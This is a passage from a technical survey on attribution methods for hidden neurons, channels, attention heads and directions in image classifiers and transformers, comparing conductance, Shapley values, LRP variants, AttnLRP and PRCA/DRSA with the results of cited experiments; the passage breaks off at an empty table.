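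"Integrated gradients at a hidden layer" can mean several things. Suppose that, as the image brightens from black, $h_1$ rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and $h_2$ does so in the second. In the redundant circuit, $h_1$ has already reached the cap when $h_2$ starts to rise, so conductance gives $h_1$ a score of 1 and $h_2$ a score of 0, although both are equally active on the final image.

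An alternative ignores the intermediate images and moves all the hidden activations together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. Both units then get 0.5 again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call this version IG-activations and distinguish it from conductance. But their formula moves only a single unit, which changes the scores of redundant units. If $h_1$ moves alone while $h_2$ stays at 1, the sum never falls below the cap and $h_1$ scores 0.

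A third version, IG-inputs, follows the same images as conductance but multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation. It approximates conductance well if the activation changes at a steady rate. Otherwise, the scores need not add up to the change in output. Arora and colleagues consider conductance "arguably the most principled" of the three, but note that recent benchmarks do not use it.

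*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that a hidden activation may rise and then fall along the path. Conductance can therefore give a non-zero score to a unit that is inactive on both the black image and the real one, because the unit was active on some half-dark image in between. This is a reason to prefer the version that moves the hidden layer directly when explaining the activations of the real image.

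### Internal influence and the dispute over completeness

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, measure only the slope. Their internal influence is its average over a chosen distribution $P$ of inputs:

$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\, P(x)\, dx$$

The score is the ordinary slope if $P$ is a single image, and it describes a whole class if $P$ covers all images of that class. The user can also choose which output to explain, such as VGG-16's "sports car" score minus its "convertible" score. For that difference, the most influential channel in one middle layer usually highlighted the top of the car.

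Leino and colleagues tested whether influence can be used to find the units a class depends on. They kept only some of the 4,096 neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and used the reduced network to decide whether an image belonged to one class. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaws, compared with 21% for the best selection of neurons by activation and 71% for the best selection by influence. Influence also did better for the other four classes, which they picked at random, and there were no false alarms. They chose the number of neurons that gave the highest recognition rate, so the gain over the full network may be smaller on new images, but selection by activation had the same advantage.

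Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a unit computes $h = -x$ and the output is $h$. For $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0, the output and the unit's conductance are both −1, but its influence is +1. Leino and colleagues reply that completeness is a requirement for attributions, while influence measures sensitivity, and that even in game theory some established measures of a player's power lack completeness. They add that integrated gradients may rely on the network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, such as the darkened photographs along the path.

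The sign example is a matter of definition, since increasing $h$ would raise the output even though its present value lowers it. A stronger objection is that influence depends on how a neuron's weights are scaled. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged but halves the neuron's influence. Its conductance and its gradient times activation stay the same. A ranking of neurons by influence therefore depends partly on the arbitrary scale of the weights that training produced.

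### The 2018 tests of conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained to assign one of 1,000 labels to photographs from ImageNet. For each of 100 images, they ablated the ten channels with the highest conductance one at a time and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They repeated this with the other scores and ran a similar test on a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the correlation between each score and the effect of ablation.

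| Score | ImageNet network | Review network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Conductance came second in both. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test artificially favours gradient times activation, because ablating one channel at a time is much like computing a gradient in one large step. The redundant circuit is evidence for this, since ablation and gradient times activation agree perfectly there and both miss the units that produced the output. But gradient times activation is still the best choice for predicting only the effect of removing one channel, since it did that most accurately.

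They then ablated channels together, in order of conductance, until the network changed its answer. This took an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 channels. Only three images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they instead ablated the ten channels with the highest internal influence, the answer changed for just 5 of the 100 images. They give no figure for gradient times activation, the most interesting alternative.

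The last test was feature selection. From four sets of five ImageNet labels, they took about 30 training images per label, picked the channels with the highest total score for any label and trained a linear classifier on those channels alone. These are the accuracies on held-out images, in per cent, over all four sets:

| Score | 5 channels | 10 channels | 15 channels | 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
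| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |

Conductance's advantage over gradient times activation shrinks from 12 points to 3 as the number of channels grows. With only about 20 test images per label, small differences are weak evidence. The test also measures how well labels can be predicted from the channels, so it supports the claim that conductance finds class-specific channels more strongly than the claim that the original network relied on them.

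Shrikumar and colleagues found less benefit from conductance. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they reset the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from baseline and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the slope times the difference from baseline, which needs only one gradient. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline backwards through the network, had an error of 145.7. However, like LRP, DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

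### Neuron Shapley

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat a network's channels as the members and its performance $V$, such as its accuracy on a set of images, as the earnings. They switch a channel off by fixing it at its mean output, which disturbs the later layers less than setting it to zero. The score of channel $i$ is the average improvement from switching it on, over all orders in which one could switch on the channels:

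$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of channels that come before $i$ in the order. The Shapley value is the only way to divide up the full performance that gives zero to a channel with no effect in any combination, gives equal scores to interchangeable channels, and adds up correctly when $V$ is a sum of several measures. (*Playing the network backward* derives gradients and LRP from a game as well, but its players choose routes through the network instead of joining groups.)

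Ghorbani and Zou score the units in all layers together, so their Shapley values are not directly comparable with conductance. Suppose two layers have one unit each, and the first unit feeds the second, which produces an output of 1. Each unit has a conductance of 1 because it is the only one in its layer. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each because neither unit produces the output without the other.

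Calculating Shapley values exactly would require trying every combination of channels, so they sample random orders. They skip combinations with too few channels on for the network to work, and concentrate on channels whose place among the top 100 is still uncertain. In Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 channels, removing the ten highest-scoring channels reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels had no effect.

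Reducing accuracy to chance took twice as many channels when they were ranked by conductance instead of Shapley value. For the class "carousel", accuracy was 64% after removing the top ten channels by conductance and 20% after removing the top ten by Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for harmful channels in a network that classifies faces by gender. Removing the channels with the most negative Shapley values raised accuracy on a demographically balanced set from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Removing 105 channels chosen by conductance raised overall accuracy only to 88.7%.

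These comparisons somewhat favour Shapley values, just as single ablations favour gradient times activation, because the Shapley score averages the effect of switching channels off and the test measures that same effect. Conductance divides up the logit of one image at a time, and averaging it over many images doesn't make it a measure of accuracy. Still, the Shapley results are strong for finding a few channels whose removal changes a network's performance.

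Later work has extended the approach. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) gives each unit a separate score for each part of the output, such as every pixel of a generated face. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) ranks neurons in networks that learn one task after another.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In recent studies, activation alone was a poor guide to which hidden units matter. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, scored ResNet-50's channels with integrated gradients on 50,000 images. They then looked for groups of channels that contribute together and ablated the group most closely associated with a class. Removing a class this way took fewer channels than using groups based on activation. They also found that a channel's positive and negative contributions tend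 to be similarly large in early layers, so adding them up can hide most of the channel's effect. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared eight scores for selecting neurons in language models. Gradient times activation did best on the paper's coverage measure, at 9.94%, against 6.31% for the gradient alone, and scores based only on activation did worst.

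It is less clear whether a path integral improves on a single gradient. *NeurFlow* (2025) scored the links between neurons in image classifiers and found higher correlations for integrated gradients than for LRP or plain gradients. *LAYA* (2025) scored whole layers and found that, on a data set of artworks, removing the layer ranked first by gradient times activation lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.57, compared with 0.47 for integrated gradients. This is again a single ablation, the kind of test that favours gradient times activation.

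Arora and colleagues tested neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, on its choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They kept the highest-scoring neurons, fixed the rest at their average values and measured how much of the model's preference remained. A score derived from LRP, using one backward pass, did better than IG-activations, using ten passes, in almost every setting, and about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference. On a benchmark that scores larger components, the LRP-derived score and a single-gradient approximation both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for IG-inputs and 0.16 for IG-activations. These comparisons didn't include conductance, which might have done better.

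### Choosing a score and a baseline

| Question | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which units support or oppose this answer, as a first look? | Gradient times activation | One forward and one backward pass |
| What would removing this unit change? | Ablation, after a shortlist by gradient times activation | One forward pass per unit |
| How does the change from a baseline divide among a layer's units? | Conductance, or integrated gradients with the whole layer moving | One forward and one backward pass per step |
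| How sensitive is a class score to small changes in a unit? | Internal influence | One forward and one backward pass per image |
| Which units does performance on a data set depend on, backups included? | Neuron Shapley | Thousands of evaluations of the network |

Integrated gradients scores depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels in the input match it and get no credit, so units that detect a black cat may score too low. A similar input from another class is a better baseline for explaining why a network chose one class over the other. Arora and colleagues did this with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the average input, random training examples and blurred images as other options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions and that every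 study should report its own.

If scores are meant to predict the effect of an ablation, their baseline should match the ablation's replacement value. *FlyHack* (2026) compared scores for single connections in a model of the fly's visual system with the effects of ablating each connection in turn, using three replacement values: zero, an average and the value from a contrasting input. The scores ranked the important connections highly with every baseline, but the predicted size of an effect was meaningful only when the ablation used the same replacement value as the score. Changing the baseline may therefore preserve a ranking of channels but invalidate a claim that a channel supplied 30% of a logit.

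By completeness, conductance scores should sum to roughly $F(x) - F(x')$, and if they don't, the path needs more steps. In the digit classifier of Shrikumar and colleagues, going from 10 steps to 100 nearly doubled the running time, from 564 to 1,083 seconds, and hardly changed the error. Slope times difference from baseline took 14 seconds. Neuron Shapley needs far more computation for a single image, since most channels of a small face classifier needed up to 10,000 samples each even with the faster algorithm. The gap closes for scores over a whole data set, because conductance must repeat its steps for every image. According to Ghorbani and Zou, the two methods then need about the same amount of computation.

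## Computing hidden-layer relevance in transformers

Most current text classifiers and many image classifiers are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and keeps a list of activations for each token, called its residual stream. Every block of layers adds its output to the stream, and the last layer computes the logits from the result. Attention blocks move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of weighted sums of the token's activations. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query by every token's key, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of all the tokens' values. Feed-forward blocks, which are ordinary hidden layers, then process each token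 separately. Layer normalisation keeps each token's activations in a stable range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

The residual stream causes little trouble for LRP because addition is a weighted sum, so the basic rule can divide relevance between the stream's old contents and the block's output. At each point, relevance comes back both through the block and around it. The program by Lee and Millan Arias therefore processes each operation only after relevance has arrived from every later operation that used its result. Attention and normalisation are harder to handle, because attention multiplies activations by each other and normalisation divides by a number that depends on the input.

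### Why products and normalisation break the sums

For the product $y = qk$ with $q = 2$ and $k = 3$, the slope with respect to $q$ is 3, so gradient times activation gives $q$ a score of 6. The slope with respect to $k$ is 2, so $k$ also gets 6. The scores sum to 12, twice the output. Halving each score to 3 makes them sum to the output.

An attention head contains two such products: queries times keys, and attention weights times values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that applying the epsilon rule to both factors of a matrix product doubles the total relevance. They also show that splitting the relevance equally between the factors gives their Shapley values when the baseline is zero, since the product is zero if either factor is missing. Ablating either factor therefore removes the whole output, even though each receives only half the relevance, as in the earlier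 case of two units that are both required.

When a product has more than two factors, halving the relevance at each multiplication gives results that depend on the order of multiplication. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, they receive 6 each and the last number receives 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the first number receives 12 and the others receive 6 each. They also compared two digit classifiers that used attention without softmax. The classifiers had identical weights and computed the same function, differing only in the order of multiplication, but the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was 0.79. In a standard transformer, the softmax separates the two products and fixes their order, but the equal split is still a convention.

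Normalisation has the opposite effect on the total. Suppose a simplified normalisation layer divides two activations, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 4$, by their length $r = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} = 5$, and the logit is $f = 5x_1/r = 3$.

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1.92 | −1.92 | 0 |
| The same with $r$ fixed at 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Drop in the logit after ablation | 3 | −2 | 1 |

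The first row must sum to zero because the sum of gradient times activation is exactly the logit's response to scaling both activations, and scaling both up by 1% leaves the logit unchanged. Fixing $r$ turns the layer into multiplication by a constant and restores the sum. But it also hides the effect of $x_2$, which lowers the logit from 5 to 3 by increasing the divisor.

Real normalisation layers add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance, so a little relevance survives. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that the surviving fraction is

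$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]},$$

which is about one millionth for a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$. Batch normalisation avoids this problem because its constants no longer change after training, whereas a transformer computes the mean and divisor afresh for every token.

### Conservative propagation

Ali and colleagues address the problem by treating the attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants, fixed at their values for the given input. An attention head is then a weighted sum of values, so the basic LRP rule applies. The method takes little code to implement. The user marks the weights and divisors as constants, so that the library computes no gradient through them, and then multiplies gradients by activations at the chosen layer. Biases can still absorb some relevance.

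The paper tested the scores on nine data sets, mostly of short texts and film reviews. For the text classifiers, the test began with a text made entirely of blank tokens and restored the real ones from most to least relevant. A good ranking makes the probability of the correct class rise early, which gives a large area under the curve:

| Score | SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews | Emotions in tweets |
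|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Normalisation constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement came from normalisation. Fixing only the attention weights made the IMDB result slightly worse. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the unmodified gradient scores tended to fall as the logit rose, so the scores could not be read as shares of the logit.

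At hidden layers, conservative propagation can score feed-forward neurons, values, whole heads and the entries of the residual stream. Queries and keys always get zero, because they affect the output only through the attention weights, which the method treats as constants. A neuron in an earlier layer also gets zero if it affects the output only through these weights. Suppose a neuron marks a patch as part of a bird, and its only effect is that a later head gives the patch more weight. The neuron gets no relevance, even if the network would misclassify the picture without it.

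Relevance can also change as it passes back through a feed-forward neuron's activation function. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. When the sum entering a GELU neuron is 1, its activation is 0.84 but its slope is 1.08, so gradient times activation gives the incoming sum 29% more relevance than the neuron itself had. LRP's usual rule for such functions passes the relevance on unchanged. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early LRP code for transformers applied its rules only inside attention blocks and left out this step. Two LRP programs for transformers may therefore assign different relevance to every neuron below the last feed-forward block.

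### AttnLRP

Earlier methods also tried to propagate relevance through attention. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped LRP at a hidden layer to score a transformer's heads before pruning. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, proposed a rule that keeps total relevance constant through attention layers and skip connections. Achtibat and colleagues found that these and similar rules could produce enormous relevances, which reached $10^{15}$ in one example where those from AttnLRP and conservative propagation stayed between −4 and 4. The cause is the softmax, which gives a positive weight even to a query-key score of zero. A rule that passes all the relevance down may assign some of it to that zero, and the next step then divides by a number close to zero.

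AttnLRP treats normalisation as conservative propagation does but also sends relevance back to the queries and keys. It halves the relevance at each product. For the softmax it uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual scores. If $x_i$ is a query-key score, $s_i$ the resulting attention weight and $R'_i$ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big).$$

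Suppose an attention head averages two tokens with values 4 and 0 and query-key scores 1 and 0. The attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 2.92. Conservative propagation assigns all 2.92 to the first value. AttnLRP assigns half, 1.46, to the first value and the other half to the first attention weight. From the attention weight's half, the softmax rule passes a relevance of $1 \times (1.46 - 0.73 \times 1.46) = 0.39$ to the query-key score, which the query and key split equally. The remaining 1.07 of that half is not assigned to any unit.

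Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by comparing it to a bias. If both scores were zero, the head would still weight the tokens equally and produce an output of 2, so the match between query and key cannot account for the whole output. In this example, setting the score of 1 to zero would lower the output by 0.92. AttnLRP's 0.39 has the right sign but is less than half of this effect, and conservative propagation assigns the match zero relevance.

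| Hidden unit | Conservative propagation | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value | All the relevance of the head's output | Half of it |
| Query or key | None | What comes through the softmax |
| Neuron that affects only a later head's values | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron that affects only a later head's attention weights | No | Yes |
| Neuron that affects only a normalisation divisor | No | No |

Both methods give a neuron a relevance for every token. Adding these up gives one score per neuron, just as a channel's relevance is summed over its positions. LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, provides these scores. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing rules for transformers ignore the signals that encode each token's position, so the total relevance is not fully conserved.

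### Does sending relevance through the softmax help?

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, with 3,200 ImageNet photographs, and on a classifier of IMDB reviews that they built by adding a trained output layer to the language model LLaMA 2. They removed input tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area is better.

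| Method | Photographs | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| Conservative propagation, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 |
| Conservative propagation, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 |

AttnLRP also used the gamma rule on the photographs, which accounted for nearly all of its advantage there. The paper recommends leaving out the softmax step for standard vision transformers when computing time matters. Sending relevance through the softmax made a larger difference on the reviews.

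You et al. came to a different conclusion with BERT, a smaller text transformer. They removed one token at a time and compared the change in the logit with the token's relevance. On the short SST reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for conservative propagation and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the improvement came from bypassing the softmax in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the Taylor expansion is too local, because when several query-key scores are large and similar, small changes in the scores hardly affect the attention weights, but removing one token changes the weights a lot.

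Removing a single token has the weakness seen earlier with redundant units. The ranking changed when You and colleagues removed many tokens in sequence, with AttnLRP slightly ahead on SST (0.83 against 0.79) but behind on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75). For ViT-B/16, *Playing the network backward* reports a localisation score of 0.711 with fixed attention weights and 0.624 with an ordinary gradient through the attention block. That gradient lacks AttnLRP's rules, so the comparison supports fixing the weights over using the ordinary gradient, but not over using AttnLRP.

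Conservative propagation with the gamma rule is therefore a reasonable default for heatmaps of a vision classifier. However, these experiments all scored input tokens, and a method could rank patches well but fail to identify the neurons that direct attention to them.

### Tests on heads and neurons

Achtibat and colleagues tried their scores on hidden neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model. The model completed a prompt about where ice bears live with "Arctic", and one neuron in layer 17, which responded to texts about cold, had an especially high relevance. Switching it off while strongly amplifying a neuron for sweets made the model place the bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons affect the output, but not that the relevances are accurate, since amplifying the second neuron might have been enough on its own to change the answer.

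Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested scores for internal components more systematically, though only in language models. Their method starts with the weights that connect the residual stream to the logit of the correct next word, and carries them back through the network, adjusting them at each block. Multiplying a component's output by the adjusted weights at its layer gives the component's score. Like AttnLRP, the method uses a Taylor expansion for the softmax, and by default it sends half of a head's relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. It also divides relevance in modern feed-forward blocks, where each neuron multiplies a content signal by a gate.

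One experiment ranked all attention heads and feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then restored them from the top of the ranking and measured how much of the correct word's probability came back. The two tasks were completing factual statements and choosing the right name in a sentence with two people.

| Ranking | Factual statements | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
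| Gradient-based estimate of patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Attention heads by activation | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| Random | 27.6 | 27.5 |

Scores above 100 are possible because the network can be more confident without the components that oppose the answer. The strong result for activation is surprising, but that ranking covers only heads, which are far larger components than neurons. Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores for the 1,024 heads with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation and measures the change in the output. On the names task, the correlation was 0.80 and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. On long passages, their method took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371.

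They then varied how much relevance went through each path. Scores for input tokens were best when 50–70% went through the values and content signals. Scores for heads and neurons were best when about 20% went that way and the other 80% went through queries, keys and gates. This is the most direct evidence that a method for hidden units should not treat attention weights as constants, even if doing so gives good heatmaps. The evidence comes from a single set of factual statements, and classifiers may behave differently.

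The scores are also better used as a ranking than as shares of the total. The softmax step loses about 2.3% of the relevance per layer, and by the time the relevance reaches the input, the normalised error in its total is 0.73. For gradient times activation, the error is 1.01, about the value expected if normalisation had reduced the sum to zero.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the scores instead of dividing relevance into shares. Each training step picks a random number $k$ and keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components. It moves the other components' activations towards their values on a contrasting input, then adjusts the scores to better preserve the model's original answer. Because $k$ varies, a single training run produces a ranking for every size of subset. The first training step is closely related to gradient times activation and, averaged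 over many values of $k$, to integrated gradients. Further training corrects the errors of these approximations, but training needs many examples of one task, so the method doesn't explain a single answer.

The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tasks for language models, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It also beat AttnLRP and integrated gradients in the paper's own comparison. The benchmark keeps between 0.1% and 100% of the model's components and measures the remaining preference for the correct answer, counting the full model's preference as 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the reduced networks preferred the correct answer several times more strongly than the full model did. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a second measure, which counts how often small subsets of components give the right answer, and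 the method does well on that too. But a ranking can earn a high benchmark score by putting the components that oppose the answer last. Adding the same number to every component's score also doesn't change the ranking, so a trained score of zero does not mean that a component had no effect.

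## Choosing what to score: neurons, channels or directions

So far the relevance scores have mostly been for single neurons or channels, because the network stores its activations that way. But a researcher can describe the same activations along other axes, which changes the scores even though the network, the input and the attribution method stay the same.

### How the axes change the scores

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations $a = (3, 1)$, and the logit's slopes with respect to them are $c = (0, 2)$. Gradient times activation gives the neurons relevances of 0 and 2. The first neuron is more active, but the logit does not respond to it.

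Let the vector $u$, of length 1, hold a direction's weights on the neurons. The activation along the direction is $u^\top a$, the slope of the logit along it is $u^\top c$, and its relevance is the product of the two. Any pair of directions at right angles divides the same total of 2:

| Axes | First score | Second score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two neurons | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Along the activation vector, and across it | 2 | 0 | 2 |
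| Along the most relevant direction, and across it | 4.16 | −2.16 | 2 |

In the second row, all the activation lies along the first axis, so that axis gets all the relevance. In the third row, the first axis is about $(0.58, 0.81)$, halfway between the directions of $a$ and $c$. For a single input, the highest relevance any direction can have is $(a^\top c + \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert)/2$, and the lowest is the same expression with the plus sign replaced by a minus. The highest can be large even when the total is zero. With $a = (3, 0)$ and $c = (0, 2)$, neither neuron has any relevance, but one direction scores 3 and another, at right angles to it, scores −3. A high score for a specially chosen direction therefore means little without the score for the rest of the activation.

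We cannot use ablation to decide which axes are right. If the logit is twice the second activation, removing the part of $a$ that lies along the most relevant direction lowers the logit by exactly 4.16. But this leaves activations of about $(1.5, -1.08)$, and a ReLU neuron can never have a negative activation. In a real network, the layers above would then receive inputs that never occurred in training.

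The sign of a relevance score is also harder to interpret for a direction. Reversing $u$ changes the sign of both factors, so the relevance stays the same. A positive score can mean that a feature is present and supports the class, or that its opposite is present and the feature would have counted against the class. This ambiguity does not arise for a ReLU neuron, because its activation is never negative.

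### Building a layer of directions

Chormai and colleagues score directions by inserting a virtual layer into the trained network. The layer multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix $U$, which rotates the axes without stretching anything, and then rotates them back. They divide the columns of $U$ into blocks $U_1, \dots, U_K$, one for each subspace:

$$a' = \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k U_k^\top a = a$$

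The network's output is unchanged, but relevance now passes through units that the researcher has chosen. Applying LRP's basic rule to the virtual layer gives subspace $k$ a relevance of

$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c),$$

where $c_j = R_j / a_j$ for every active neuron and $c_j = 0$ for every inactive one. These relevances add up to the layer's total. In a convolutional layer, $a$ holds the activations of all channels at one position, so the same matrix applies at every position. Continuing the propagation from one subspace down to the pixels produces a heatmap for that subspace alone, as in the earlier example of the basketball court, outfits, faces and ball. The cost grows with the number of subspaces, since each needs its own backward pass.

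The formula also works for gradient times activation, where $c$ is the gradient, and for integrated gradients with a zero baseline, where $c$ is the average gradient. Shapley values do not fit the formula, so Chormai and colleagues first compute them for the channels, then use the LRP rule for the final step.

Two attribution methods that agree on every neuron can disagree on a direction. For example, with activations $a = (1, 0)$ and slopes $(1, 1)$, LRP's basic rule and gradient times activation both give the neurons scores of 1 and 0. Along the diagonal between the two neurons, gradient times activation gives 1 but LRP gives 0.5, because LRP sets the inactive neuron's entry in $c$ to zero.

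### Finding the most relevant direction

The usual way to summarise a layer in a few directions is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds those along which the activations are largest or vary most. The network may ignore such directions completely. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) instead looks for the $d$ directions with the highest average relevance over a set of images, usually images of one class:

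$$\max_U \; \mathbb{E}\big[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I$$

This problem has an exact solution, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the matrix

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[a c^\top + c a^\top\big].$$

An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix does so. Here each eigenvalue is twice the average relevance of its direction. In the two-neuron example, the matrix has rows $(0, 6)$ and $(6, 4)$ and eigenvalues of 8.32 and −4.32, so the average relevances are 4.16 and −2.16. Replacing $c$ with $a$ turns PRCA into PCA without centring, so PCA is a natural comparison.

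Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on 50 ImageNet classes. For each class they took 500 training images and recorded $a$ and $c$ at 20 random positions in each, in a middle layer of VGG16 with 512 channels. They kept only the relevance that passed through a single direction, computed its heatmap for new images and scored it by patch-flipping. They repeated the test on NFNet, a more recent image classifier, and on a ResNet18 that classifies scenes. These are the areas under the patch-flipping curve with LRP, where lower is better:

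| Relevance passes through | VGG16 | NFNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| A random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| The most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| The first PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| The first PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

On VGG16, one PRCA direction gave a better heatmap than all 512 channels together. Chormai and colleagues suggest that negative relevance elsewhere in the layer hides mildly relevant parts of the image, and that using a single positive direction leaves out this negative relevance. The resulting heatmap is useful for seeing the support for a class, but not the evidence against it. On NFNet, the PCA direction did worse than a random one, which is strong evidence that large activations can be irrelevant. On ResNet18, PRCA's and PCA's scores were too close to tell apart, with error bars of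 up to 0.42. When the researchers used Shapley values instead of LRP on VGG16, PRCA's advantage over PCA shrank to 5.75 against 6.07 (lower is better), and the whole layer did best at 5.30.

The total relevances show the same effect as the two-neuron example. On VGG16, the PRCA direction had an average relevance of 13.63, more than the whole layer's 11.47, so the total relevance of the remaining directions must have been negative. The best single channel had an average relevance of only 0.97.

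Although these tests count as LRP, the choice of direction on VGG16 depended on little more than the gradient. Chormai and colleagues used the basic rule in every layer above the one they analysed, so $c$ was the gradient at the active neurons. The gamma rule affected only the heatmaps, through the layers below.

PRCA may also protect explanations against tampering. An attacker can change an image almost invisibly so that the classifier's answer stays the same but the heatmap resembles that of another picture. Chormai and colleagues did this to 50 images of Tibetan terriers. The heatmaps computed through the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original than to the attacker's target, while the full heatmaps moved closer to the target. Adding more PRCA directions brought back the effect of the manipulation, so the protection depends on discarding most of the layer.

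### Separating several relevant features

A single direction cannot show that a class depends on several features. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole layer into subspaces, each of which should be very relevant for some inputs and irrelevant for others. It chooses the orthogonal matrix $U$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{M}^{0.5}_{k}\; \mathbb{M}^{2}_{n}\big[\max(0, R_{k,n})\big], \qquad \mathbb{M}^{p}[t] = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

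Here $R_{k,n}$ is the relevance of subspace $k$ for example $n$. The inner average, over examples, squares the relevances and so rewards a few high values more than many moderate ones. The outer average, over subspaces, takes square roots and so penalises a subspace that is hardly ever relevant. Suppose two examples have a relevance of 4 each, to be divided between two subspaces:

| Division | Subspace 1 | Subspace 2 | Objective |
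|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one subspace | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| An equal mixture in both | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| One subspace for each example | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 2.83 |

There is no exact solution this time, so the program starts from a random orthogonal matrix and improves it gradually. It takes a small step in the direction that increases the objective, makes the matrix orthogonal again, and repeats this 5,000 times. Different starting matrices can give different results, so Chormai and colleagues ran the program three times and kept the best one. This took about ten minutes per class for 512 channels.

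The test of DRSA divided each layer into four equal-sized subspaces and removed patches according to all four heatmaps in parallel. DSA, a comparison method, uses the same objective with $a$ in place of $c$, so it separates activation patterns without using the output.

| Four subspaces | VGG16 | NFNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
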